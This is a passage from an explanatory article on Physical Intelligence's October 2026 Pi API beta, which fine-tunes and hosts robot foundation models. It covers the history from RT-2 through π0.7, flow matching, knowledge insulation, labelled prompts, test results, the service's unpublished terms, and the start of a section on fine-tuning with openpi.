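# The Physical Intelligence API Beta for Robot Foundation Models (October 2026)

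## Physical Intelligence and robot foundation models

The Pi API is an online service from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence (PI) for training and running models that control robots. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use software that another company runs. PI announced the service on 13 October 2026 in a blog post, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). It is in beta, an early version with limited access, and developers apply through a waitlist. Those admitted can upload recordings from their own robots, train PI's latest models further on them, and then let PI's computers control the robot over the internet.

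App developers already use language models through an API, sending text to a company's servers and receiving text back. Eight months before the launch, Physical Intelligence (2026) complained that robotics had no equivalent, and that anyone with an idea for a robot had to write controllers, build data pipelines and train models before starting on the application. The reasons are the way engineers have made robots work and the kind of data robots need to learn from.

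### Robots before foundation models

Most industrial robots repeat fixed motions, such as making the same weld in the same spot on an assembly line, and engineers arrange everything around them so that the motion always fits. This works badly when objects vary. In its October 2024 announcement of its first model, Physical Intelligence used laundry as the example: a scripted set of motions can sometimes fold a t-shirt that lies flat on a table, but a pile of clothes crumples differently every time, and no script covers every case.

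For less predictable work, roboticists split the problem into modules, as Karol Hausman, PI's chief executive, recounts in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, one of PI's investors. A perception module located an object, a planning module computed a path for the arm, and a control module drove the motors along it. Each module grew its own research community, with its own conferences. Researchers later replaced the hand-written rules inside the modules with learned ones, which helped, but they kept the hand-offs between modules, and Hausman blames those hand-offs for what went wrong. For example, if the perception module passes on only the position of a crumpled shirt, the planning module has very little information to work with.

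The alternative was to train one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. That network was the robot's entire policy, the term roboticists use for whatever chooses a robot's next actions based on what it observes. Hausman says such a network, which learned only from its robots' experience, needed a great deal of data and still failed at tasks that required common sense.

### RT-2

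In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind supplied the common sense by starting from vision-language models, which take in images and text, answer in text, and have already been trained on enormous quantities of both from the web. The team wrote the robot's movements as text so that such a model could produce them. Each action specified a shift of the robot's hand along three axes, a rotation about three axes, a gripper setting, and whether the task was finished. The team divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps, so an action became a string of eight whole numbers. The model received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and answered with the numbers. The robot moved, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated. The team called this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

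In his newsletter article *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) describes the test that convinced Hausman, who was then on the RT-2 team. The researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of three celebrities and typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift", and the robot did it. The robot recordings had not included Taylor Swift, so the model must have learned her face and name from the web and connected them to a pushing or carrying motion from the recordings.

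In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 did no better than its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, on tasks from the training data, but succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. They also reported that RT-2 learned no new motions from web data. It could pick up and place objects that no robot had ever handled, but only using motions that appeared in the robot recordings. This largely explains why a company selling robot models in 2026 still asks its customers for recordings.

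RT-2, the first VLA, already controlled robots from the cloud because it was too large to run on board. The largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights). It was also slow, sending only one to three commands a second over the network, while a version with 5 billion parameters sent about five.

### The company

Five of RT-2's authors co-founded PI in 2024: Hausman, Brian Ichter, Quan Vuong, Chelsea Finn of Stanford University and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley. The other two founders were Adnan Esmail, an engineer, and Lachy Groom, an investor who had worked at the payments company Stripe. In the company's first public interview, BNN Bloomberg's *Physical Intelligence is building a brain for robots*, Hausman described the goal as "a universal model that can power any robot or any physical device".

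PI does not sell robots. From the start, it planned to buy various types from other manufacturers and train its software on them, as PYMNTS reported in 2024. Hausman defended this approach in the Sequoia Capital interview by pointing out that more than a decade ago, robots could clean an entire house if a person controlled them remotely. The arms and grippers were evidently good enough, but the robots couldn't decide how to move without a person. He thinks a company that works only on this problem makes more progress on it than one that designs a single robot for a single job.

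Hausman's interviewers suggested that robot hands have improved greatly and that dicing an onion may only now have become possible. Hausman agreed that the hands had improved, but said that simple grippers could have chopped vegetables before if something capable had operated them, and that even on simple robots the models had not matched a human operator. He seems right that better models would get more out of existing machines, but this does not settle whether separate companies should make the model and the machine. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) lists Tesla among PI's rivals, and Tesla is developing its own Optimus robots.

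This choice makes PI's technical problem harder, because its models have to work on robot bodies that it did not design. A particular robot body, with its arms, grippers, cameras and controls, is called an embodiment, and embodiments differ in ways that affect a model. For example, a single arm with a gripper may need seven numbers to describe its position, while two arms on a wheeled base with a lifting torso need 18. PI's approach is what it calls a robot foundation model, a single large model that trains on many robots and tasks and serves as the common starting point for new ones.

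### Folding a shirt, half a second at a time

PI released its first such model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), in October 2024 and tested it on tasks that included shirt folding. The paper *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to follow a single control step on a typical two-armed set-up.

A robot folding a t-shirt on a table might have two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, and three cameras, one facing the scene and one on each wrist. At the start of a step, the model receives an image from each camera, fourteen numbers (six joint angles and a gripper position for each arm), and a text instruction such as "fold the shirt". It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements produced all at once. For π0, a chunk contains 50 actions, each with fourteen numbers, one command for every joint and gripper.

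The robot carries out 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second. After 25 actions, the model computes a new chunk from new camera images, and the robot drops the rest of the old one. The team allowed about five minutes for each attempt at a shirt, enough time for about 600 chunks.

The model produces actions in chunks because it can't compute them one at a time as fast as the robot needs them. At 50 actions a second, the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but π0 took 73 milliseconds to compute its output on a consumer graphics card. If it produced one action at a time, as RT-2 did, the arms would spend most of their time waiting. A chunk of 50 actions keeps them moving, but it also means the robot acts on old camera images for half a second. If a sleeve slips just after the cameras take their images, the arms carry on as if it hadn't until the model computes the next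 chunk. Running the model on a separate computer adds a little more delay. A Wi-Fi connection to a nearby machine added 13 milliseconds in the team's measurements, and a distant data centre can add more.

PI's later models keep this loop. π0.7, presented in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*), also outputs 50 actions at a time, of which the robot performs 15 or 25. It can take richer inputs, including several seconds of earlier images and a prompt that specifies how fast and how well the robot should do the job. The team also had it fold shirts on a pair of UR5e arms. These are longer and much heavier than the arms behind most of PI's data, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so a way of folding that suits the smaller arms does not suit them. The model had not been trained on any recordings of that robot folding laundry, and roboticists call success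 under such conditions zero-shot.

### Where the training data comes from

A VLA learns to output sensible chunks mostly by imitating demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot remotely. At each moment, the recording pairs readings from the robot's cameras and joints with the operator's command. Training adjusts the model's weights until it outputs something close to the operator's commands when shown the same images.

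Training data was much easier to get for language models than for robots, because developers could collect text that people had already put on the web. There was no comparable store of joint angles and motor commands, so robot companies have to record their own in real time, on real machines, usually with an operator for each. For RT-2, Google used 13 robots over 17 months, and by Lee's account its workers steered them through tasks more than 130,000 times. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of PI's own demonstrations, roughly five years of full-time work for one operator, and believed this to be by far the largest robot learning experiment up to then. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than ten million hours to read. Hours of reading and hours of robot demonstrations aren't equivalent,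 but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters.

Robot data is also hard to reuse on other robots. A demonstration records what one robot did, as seen from its particular camera positions, whereas a page of text is equally useful to different language models. Physical Intelligence wrote in 2024 that, before general models, teaching a robot a new skill meant collecting large amounts of data with that particular robot for that particular application.

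Some developers hope to get around the shortage of robot data with video, which is plentiful. In *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), Runway, a company known for video generation, calls real-world robot data "scarce and expensive" and expects the best policies to learn from video instead. The RT-2 results give some reason for doubt, since that model learned no new motions from web images and text, although the paper suggests that videos of people might teach them. PI trains π0.7 on both videos of people and robot recordings. Video shows how a hand moves but contains no commands for a gripper, and it is still unclear how much robot demonstration it can replace.

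PI's main remedy is to pool recordings from many robots and tasks. A foundation model first trains on everything available, including clumsy attempts, and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of recordings for one robot or one task. Clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them would not learn how to recover from one, while a model trained only on the mixed material would be slow and unreliable. The owner of a new robot has to record only the smaller set used for fine-tuning. For π0, Black and colleagues needed about 5 hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. One operator can record 5 hours in an afternoon, but 100 hours takes several weeks, which is a noticeable burden for a small company.

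Fine-tuning requires a foundation model to start from, and Physical Intelligence (PI) released one, π0, for free on 4 February 2025. Its weights and code are open, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and PI added example code for connecting it to other people's robots. By February 2026, the complaint that robotics had no ready-made models was therefore somewhat overstated, partly because of PI's own releases. But developers still had to find graphics processors, convert their recordings into the right format, train the model and keep it running. With the Pi API, PI trains the model and runs it on computers that PI manages, and the developer supplies the robot and the demonstrations.

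## What the API beta offers and who can use it

A company that wants a two-armed robot to fold shirts would use the Pi API roughly as follows. Its staff steer the robot through the folding many times, record each attempt and upload the recordings to PI. They then start a fine-tuning run on PI's computers. The robot uses the resulting model through what PI calls a hosted gateway, an internet address where it sends observations and receives action chunks. The staff watch the robot fold, note where it goes wrong, record demonstrations that cover those cases, and train again.

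PI settled on this cycle after working closely with companies on their robots. The problems varied by job and included an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, and a part that landed in the wrong position. The process for fixing them was much the same each time, so PI built the API to let developers run the cycle themselves.

PI's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* describes access to fine-tuned models, although its title might suggest a model that works on any robot straight away. It does not say whether a developer can run the basic model as it is, without uploading data. Sacra's investor profile, *Physical Intelligence*, likewise takes the launch examples as evidence that partners can adapt the models, not that one unchanged model can do every task reliably. PI's π0.7 did fold shirts on arms for which it had no laundry recordings, so some jobs may need little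 or no new data, but a customer would be unwise to count on that.

PI also says the newest model in the API needs less data for fine-tuning and has performed better for its partners, but it gives no figures for either claim. Needing less data matters a good deal to a small company, which might otherwise spend weeks recording demonstrations for a hard task.

### The work PI takes over

PI says the service should remove three obstacles: machine-learning infrastructure, compute and complex data pipelines. The infrastructure is the software that spreads a training run over many processors, restarts it after a crash, and keeps the finished model online. Compute means the graphics processors that train and run a large model. A data pipeline turns raw recordings into training material, for example by matching the images from three cameras with the joint readings from the same instant. Developers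 still have to do some of this data work themselves, because the recordings begin on their own machines.

Developers could already do all of this themselves with PI's open models, π0 and its successor π0.5. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), an article of 24 October on a Chinese technology site, likens such releases to a semi-finished product. It is hard to say how many developers can do the remaining work, but Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* ("Has embodied AI reached its API moment too?"), guesses that about a thousand people in China can make real use of the tools for training open robot models further. The guess deserves some caution because Li's article warmly recommends Dexmal, a Chinese company that sells help with this training. But a robotics researcher whom 钛媒体 interviewed said that many hardware and application companies don't want to train such models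 themselves.

Chen Xiangyu, a robotics graduate student and former start-up team member, told 钛媒体 that the engineering around a robot API is familiar, because its gateway, log-ins, usage records and billing resemble those of a language-model API. He thinks the hard part is building a model that still works after outside users fine-tune it on their own data, for robots and sites its makers have never seen. If he is right, developers will judge the service mainly by PI's newer models, and a rival could copy the rest fairly easily.

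### The work that stays with the developer

PI's announcement begins with two problems that the API does not address: finding a job worth automating and building the right hardware for it. PI adds that robotic construction, robotic surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". It evidently expects its customers to be specialists who build products around the model, so a restaurant owner who wants a dishwashing robot would have to buy from one of them.

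These specialists still have to record the demonstrations. They also need a program on the robot's side that collects images, sends them to the model, carries out the movements it returns and handles late replies. The example code that Physical Intelligence released with π0 helps with this, and according to Li, Dexmal supplies a software kit that handles communication with the model and retries failed requests. PI does not mention an equivalent in its description of the Pi API, though the service would be awkward to use without one.

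The developer then has to adapt the model on site, which is where the real work starts, according to Li. A robot that puts eggs into a tray may be able to grasp and place an egg but still get stuck when an egg slips or when it has nudged the tray out of position, because nobody showed it those situations. Li argues that telling the developer to collect more data doesn't help much. Someone has to work out at which step the robot fails, and whether to record more clean attempts or to start recording from the mistake and show how to recover. PI supplies the means to retrain, but the developer, who may never have trained a robot model before, decides what to record.

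Whoever operates the robot is also responsible for safety on site, at least in practice. PI does not mention emergency stops, speed limits or fenced-off areas when it describes the service. The announcement includes a wheel loader in Utah that, with no operator inside, scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck. PI also reports that some early deployments had trouble with their network connections, but doesn't say which ones. A machine as large as the loader needs something on board that can stop it when the connection drops or the model outputs a bad movement.

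### Who can get in

Jiabin, a Singapore-based founder who works on robot applications, told 钛媒体 that developers applying for the beta must first explain what they want to do with the API. PI can use these explanations to choose among applicants, but its announcement does not give selection criteria, the number of places or an expected waiting time.

Two overlapping groups of companies had used PI's models before the launch. PI worked closely with the first group to build systems for particular jobs, and it shows six examples, including the wheel loader and an unnamed dairy partner. The second group, which PI describes as "a small number of companies", had early access to the API itself, and PI wanted to see them make progress on their own. The gallery for that group has fifteen entries, one of them a hackathon (a short event at which people build things quickly). The warehouse robotics company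 Ultra appears in both groups. Successes in the first group involved PI's own specialists, and companies now on the waitlist may not get the same help. PI says the second group got started quickly, and its best example is a company that had a robot smoothing metal parts after four days of work with the API.

Access does not seem to have widened since. On 4 November, Li still described the service as a test. On 9 November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) described it as a beta and mentioned no price and no change in who could use it.

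### Published and unpublished terms

PI has said much more about what the service does than about the conditions for using it. The table compares the two, based on the announcement of 13 October 2026. The right-hand column lists what PI leaves out of its description, though PI may well have told applicants some of it privately.

| Subject | Stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model | PI's "latest models", with newer ones to follow | Version number; whether a fine-tuned model stays the same after an update |
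| Robots | Examples ranging from two-armed robots to a wheel loader | List of supported robots; required cameras and controls |
| Data | Developers upload their own | File formats; minimum amount; ownership; whether PI may train other models on it |
| Running the model | Hosted gateway, with early use in Japan, Switzerland and the United States | Server locations; uptime commitment; guaranteed response time |
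| Fine-tuned weights | Developers reach the model through the gateway | Whether they can download it |
| Price | Nothing | Charges for training and for running the model |
| Access | Waitlist | Selection criteria; prohibited uses |

Outside reports on price match the table. 钛媒体 wrote on 24 October that neither prices nor any sales were public. Sacra finds no standard price per robot and no uniform contract in the announcement, and says a paid service may come later. According to Dina, people familiar with the company told Bloomberg in late October that PI had no revenue yet, which suggests that the early users had paid little or nothing.

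The unit of billing will matter as much as the rate. A robot that requests a new action chunk every half second, as π0 did, makes 57,600 requests in an eight-hour shift. Charging per request would therefore make it more expensive to update often, which a robot must do to react quickly. Dream Labs, a rival that launched its own API the same month, charges for the time the robot works, according to Li. That makes the cost easier to compare with a worker's wages.

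PI plans to keep updating the models and presents rapid updates as an advantage, which they are for developers who are still experimenting. But a factory that has spent weeks checking one fine-tuned model on its production line would want that exact model to stay available, because a new one might move the arms differently and the factory would have to repeat its checks. PI could satisfy both by keeping old versions online, as many software companies do, but its description of the service doesn't promise this.

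For many companies, the most sensitive of the open terms will be what happens to the data they upload. Physical Intelligence writes that "the more our models are used, the more we learn how to improve them". That could mean only that PI studies where its models succeed and fail, or that it trains future models on customers' uploads. The second has a precedent. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that recordings from the laundry-robot company Weave were added to the early, general training of PI's π0.6 model, and that Weave reported better results afterwards. But Weave was a close partner, and PI's description does not show whether an ordinary API customer would be asked for the same or could refuse.

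Many factories, public bodies and shops can't let their data leave the site, 钛媒体 notes, so they could use the service only if PI let them run the model on a private installation or a computer near the robot. PI says that "most" of the applications it shows ran through the cloud-hosted API, so the rest ran some other way. PI does not explain how, or whether a developer from the waitlist could ask for the same arrangement.

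The people 钛媒体 interviewed also wanted to know who is responsible when a robot fails at its task. Industrial customers in China are used to paying for a finished project after an acceptance test. If the model's supplier provides only logs and evaluations, and takes no part in acceptance tests, rollbacks or compensation, the company that built the robot application has to promise its customer a result that depends partly on a model it doesn't control.

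## The π models behind the API

π0.7, from April 2026, was the newest model PI had described in a paper when the API opened. PI does not name the version it offers, so customers may be fine-tuning π0.7 or a successor. Either way, the π0.7 paper is the best public guide to how PI's models work and how often they fail.

Since π0 in October 2024, PI has built each model from a vision-language model and a smaller network that produces the movements. In π0 these had 3 billion and 300 million parameters. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. On long jobs, it chose the next step in words before choosing movements. π0.6, from November 2025, was larger. OpenTau, a third-party code library that reimplements it, lists a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, a movement network of about 860 million parameters, and camera images with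 twice the width and height. According to papernotes' *π₀.₆ Model Card*, a set of reading notes in Chinese, PI also trained π0.6 on more data and let prompts include optional labels about how to do a task, and the model clearly beat π0.5 without fine-tuning. *π*0.6* (2025) describes versions that PI improved with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In March 2026 PI gave its models a memory of earlier images, which the company says lets them do tasks longer than ten minutes.

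### Inside π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Roughly 4 billion belong to the backbone, a vision-language model that starts from Google's Gemma 3. The backbone takes in the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the prompt.

A robot can have up to four cameras, and the model can use up to six past frames from each, taken one second apart. Processing 24 full images for every chunk would be slow, so a video encoder compresses each camera's history to take up no more room in the backbone than a single image. The history matters when the current view isn't enough. One of PI's test tasks is to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder, and without that history, a robot can't tell whether it has already added the first.

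The remaining 860 million parameters form the action expert, which uses the backbone's internal calculations to produce a chunk of 50 actions. The action expert is small because it has to run several times for each chunk. In π0, where this design began, the backbone processes the images and the prompt once, and the action expert reuses the stored result. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds per chunk with three cameras on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and up to 127 milliseconds with the video history and extra images described below.

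### Flow matching

PI trains π0.7 to make the recorded movements as probable as possible in the recorded situations. In symbols, training looks for the weights that give the highest average value of

log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded chunk, o is the recent images and joint positions, C is the prompt, and π is the probability that the model gives to that chunk. The difficulty lies in representing this probability, because a chunk for two arms with six joints and a gripper each contains 700 numbers.

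A network that outputs a single best guess for each number goes wrong when a task can be done well in several ways. Suppose half of the operators fold the left sleeve first and the other half fold the right sleeve first. The starting images look the same in both cases, so a network trained to minimise its average squared error will output the average of the two movements, which sends the gripper to the middle of the shirt.

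Flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind many image generators, avoids this by starting from random numbers and turning them into a chunk in a few steps. During training, the computer takes a recorded chunk a, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded chunk). The straight path from the noise to the chunk has the direction a − ε. Training adjusts a network v to predict that direction from the mixture, by minimising the average of

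‖v(x, τ, o, C) − (a − ε)‖²

To produce a new chunk, the computer starts with fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeatedly takes a step of size δ in the predicted direction:

x ← x + δ · v(x, τ, o, C)

π0 took ten steps of 0.1, and π0.7 takes five of 0.2. (Black and colleagues print the training direction with the opposite sign, ε − a, but their own stepping rule only works with a − ε.)

For example, if one number in the chunk has a recorded value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2, the mixture at τ = 0.3 is 0.1 and the correct direction is 1.0. Following that direction for the remaining 0.7 of the path leads from 0.1 to the recorded value of 0.8.

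For the sleeves, let +1 stand for "left first" and −1 for "right first". In the early steps, the noise fits either choice, so the network predicts a compromise between them. As τ grows, a number slightly above zero fits +1 increasingly well, and the later steps move it to +1, while a number that starts below zero ends at −1. The robot therefore commits to one sleeve, and the noise determines which.

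### Protecting what the backbone learned from the web

The backbone has already been trained on web images and text, but the action expert starts with random weights. Training traces each error backwards through the network to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. If PI trained the whole model in the ordinary way, gradients from the action expert would also change the backbone, even early in training, when the action expert's output is still nearly random.

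Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this harms the backbone. In one of their examples, a robot running π0 ignored an instruction to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash. Freezing the backbone and training only the action expert would protect the web knowledge completely. But the frozen version scored 0 percent when the team tried it, because a model trained on web images has not learned the details that precise movement depends on.

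Their solution, knowledge insulation, blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone instead learns about robots during training by predicting the recorded movements as a string of discrete symbols, much as RT-2 did. PI first compresses each chunk with a method called FAST, so the string has fewer symbols than the chunk has numbers. The total training error is the sum of the symbol error and the flow-matching error, but the flow-matching error changes only the action expert. The action expert can still use everything the backbone computes.

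When the robot runs, the model uses only the action expert, not symbols, because generating symbols one at a time is slow. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that works entirely with symbols, took about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to produce one second of movement.

The method's clearest benefit was faster training. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. π0-FAST learned as quickly as the insulated model but took twice as long to clear the table. Predicting both symbols and movements adds about 20 percent to the computation during training, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

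Other results were less clear-cut. On DROID, a public set of robot tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09, so the ranges overlap. Driess and colleagues also found that a model with unblocked gradients could follow instructions well if its training included ordinary web images and text alongside the robot data. The damage to the backbone seems real, but blocking gradients isn't the only way to limit it. The team says its model's instruction following is "still far from perfect", probably because the model can predict the action without the instruction if the robot always did the same thing in a given scene.

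### Prompts that describe how to act

π0.7 keeps knowledge insulation and most of π0.6's design. Its main new idea is a much fuller prompt. Earlier models received a short description of the task, whereas π0.7 can also receive a description of how the robot should do it. The table uses vegetable peeling as an example.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Who or what supplies it when the robot runs |
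|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | The user |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | A second model, or a person |
| Subgoal images | The gripper holding the peeler | An image-generating model |
| Speed | 8,000 steps | PI's setting for that task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint angles, or the position of the hand | Chosen for the task |

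The speed label is the length of the whole attempt, so 8,000 steps means 160 seconds on a robot that carries out 50 actions a second. PI normally asks for a length short enough that only 15 percent of the recordings of that task are shorter. During training, this label comes automatically from the recording, while people rate the quality and mark the stretches that contain mistakes.

These labels let PI train on recordings that it would otherwise have to throw away. Suppose an operator folding a shirt grasps one sleeve well, misses the other, goes back for it, and finishes late with a crooked fold. Without labels, a model trained on this recording learns to miss sleeves as readily as it learns to grasp them. With labels, the whole recording might get a quality of 2 and a speed of 4,000 steps, and only the missed grasp gets "mistake: true". The model can then connect the miss with that label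 while still learning from the good grasp and the recovery. When the robot later runs with a quality of 5 and "mistake: false", the prompt steers it away from the miss.

Ai and colleagues tested this on folding t-shirts and shorts. They ranked their human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models with and without the labels on the best 30 percent, the best 50 percent, the best 80 percent and all of them. As they added worse demonstrations, performance kept improving with labels but could fall without them. This is strong evidence for the method because both groups of models trained on the same demonstrations, although it covers only one type of task.

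To let users leave out parts of the prompt, the team removed parts at random during training. For example, 15 percent of the training examples had no speed, quality or mistake labels at all. This also makes it possible to exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each step of flow matching, the computer can work out one direction with the labels and one without, and then move further along the difference:

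v(with) + β · [v(with) − v(without)]

The team used values of β between 1.3 and 2.2 to get faster and better movements on tasks that need dexterity.

### Pictures of the next step

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should grasp the handle. A subgoal image adds this detail by showing what a camera should see once the robot finishes the current step. PI provides up to three images, one for the front camera and one for each wrist camera.

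In training, later frames from the recordings can serve as subgoal images. PI adds subgoal images to only a quarter of the training examples, because a picture of the result makes predicting movements much easier. Some of these images come from an image generator instead, so that π0.7 can handle the generator's flaws.

When the robot runs, the image generator produces the images from the current camera views and the subtask. It is based on BAGEL, an open model with 14 billion parameters that generates and edits images, which PI trains further on robot recordings and videos of people. The generator is nearly three times the size of π0.7, though PI calls it lightweight, and it takes 1.25 seconds to produce a set of images on four H100 processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime and receives new images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

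The subgoal images helped most when an instruction went against the training data. PI had recordings of robots taking food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. Earlier models struggled with the reverse task, and π0.7 needed the images to succeed at it. The image generator could apparently draw on its web training to show food in a fridge, so π0.7 only had to produce the movements that led to that picture. In another test, the team asked the robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what it had learned. π0.7 did this far better than π0.5 or π0.6.

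Broader tests of instruction following used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions in 14 scenarios, including tidying and cleaning up spills. π0.7 again did much better than both earlier models.

### One model against many specialists

PI's best results on difficult tasks used to come from specialists, which are copies of a model that PI trained further for a single task. Ai and colleagues compared a single general π0.7 model, without further training, against specialists that PI had tuned with reinforcement learning. The tasks were folding t-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making a double espresso and assembling a cardboard box. The team measured the success rate and the number of successes per hour.

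π0.7 roughly matched the specialists' success rates on all four tasks. It also completed more successful attempts per hour at box building and the harder laundry task. On six other jobs, including slicing a zucchini and replacing a trash bag, it came close to specialists that PI had fine-tuned from π0.6.

π0.7 could copy the specialists' skill because it trained on recordings they produced during their own reinforcement learning, which makes the result less surprising. When the team left out all recordings of robots acting autonomously during evaluations, the model did worse on all four tasks, mainly because it was slower. Leaving out the speed, quality and mistake labels also made it worse. A single model can evidently absorb what several specialists have learned, and PI can maintain and serve one model more easily than several. But PI had to train those specialists first, and a customer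 with a new task has no specialist for the model to copy.

### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar arm

For the shirt-folding test on the heavy UR5e arms, where PI had no laundry recordings, Ai and colleagues also tested ten of PI's most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours. The operators knew the smaller robot on which PI had recorded its folding data, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

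An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points, three for completing the folds with the edges within five inches of where they belonged and three for the look of the finished shirt. The operators succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts, and π0.7, using subgoal images, in 80 percent. The operators did a little better when partly finished shirts counted too, with 90.9 percent of the available points against 85.6 percent. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 percent, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

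With only 30 human attempts, the operators' success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can't distinguish a robot that is as good as the operators from one that is somewhat worse. The operators would also have improved with practice. The shirts started flat on the table, not in a crumpled pile.

Two tests still give good evidence that π0.7 did more than replay its recordings. Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it, but on the UR5e arms π0.7 gripped the fabric from straight above, which suits those arms' position and shape. For the other test, PI had recorded a small two-armed robot putting shirts into a grocery bag, with one arm holding the bag open. A single UR5e arm running π0.7 did the job by reaching in from above, and earlier models did much worse.

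If this works reliably, a company could record demonstrations on light, cheap arms and use the skill on industrial ones, which are harder to steer by hand. However, PI had already trained π0.7 on its recordings of the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. The shirt test doesn't cover the harder case of a customer whose robot is entirely absent from PI's data.

### The air fryer

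PI also tried π0.7 on kitchen appliances for which it had not collected demonstrations. In the best-known test, the robot had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato into the basket and close it. Ai and colleagues report that, with only that overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task.

It did much better with coaching, in which a person guided it through the steps with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After several coached attempts, the team used the instructions to train the second model, which chooses subtasks. The robot could then work through the steps without a person, and across five such tasks it did roughly as well as with live coaching. Nobody had to steer the robot by hand, so teaching new tasks this way would take much less work, provided that the model can already carry out each step.

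The team then searched the training data to find where the model had learned about air fryers. They found two of PI's own recordings of a robot closing one, and some material in DROID. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*…, a repost of a TechCrunch article, says the DROID recording shows a robot putting a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. Similar appliances also appeared in videos of people, and the backbone's web training was another possible source.

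Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because related movements may appear under other labels in such a large dataset. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because a user benefits just as much if the model recombines things it has already learned. That seems right for someone who wants to cook a sweet potato, but whether a task is new matters more to someone predicting if the model will handle an unusual machine part, because PI's recordings may contain nothing similar to recombine.

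In the article that BusinessGhana reposted, PI co-founder Sergey Levine makes the stronger claim that once a model starts to recombine what it has learned, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". A further experiment supports part of this claim. The team trained one model without the 20 percent of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The model without the varied data did much worse on short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker. This shows that variety matters, but both models were trained on the same amount of data, so the comparison can't show how quickly capabilities grow as PI adds more.

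### How often it fails

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks from its training data. It succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that was never recorded doing them. Long new tasks, such as the appliance jobs, are harder still. These can take up to five minutes and involve several stages, and the team says a single overall instruction is not enough.

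A laundry that folded 500 shirts a day at 60 to 80 percent success would have 100 to 200 badly folded or unfinished shirts each day. That may be acceptable if a person is nearby, but not if the robot is meant to work alone. PI also ran these tests itself, mostly on types of robot that it uses every day, and a customer's cameras, grippers and lighting will differ. For most paid work, π0.7 would therefore still need fine-tuning on recordings of the customer's robot and task.

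## Fine-tuning a model on a customer's robot data

PI has not published how the Pi API fine-tunes a model on a customer's recordings. The closest documented equivalent is openpi, PI's public code for fine-tuning and running its older models. The API probably automates many of the same steps, though PI may do some of them differently.

### openpi

PI released openpi on 4 February 2025 with the weights of π0 and π0-FAST, code for fine-tuning them, and several versions already fine-tuned for simple tasks. These versions were for two common research set-ups: ALOHA, a cheap two-armed robot, and DROID, which uses a single Franka arm. PI added instructions for training on the full DROID dataset in June 2025 and π0.5 in September. The openpi repository does not include π0.6 or π0.7.

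At the first release, Physical Intelligence (2025) reported that 1 to 20 hours of recordings had been enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks, whereas the hardest tasks in the π0 paper took 100 hours or more. The company warned that it had developed π0 for its own robots and that the model "may or may not work for you".

### From recordings to training examples

Every time step in a usable recording contains an image from each camera, the robot's joint positions, the operator's command and the instruction in words. These have to match in time. At 50 steps a second, if a camera lags by a tenth of a second, the model would learn to connect each image with the command the operator gave five steps later.

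The command can also differ from the measured position. To hold a sleeve firmly, an operator tells the gripper to close further than the cloth allows. The gripper stops at the cloth, so a model trained to output the measured position would barely squeeze.

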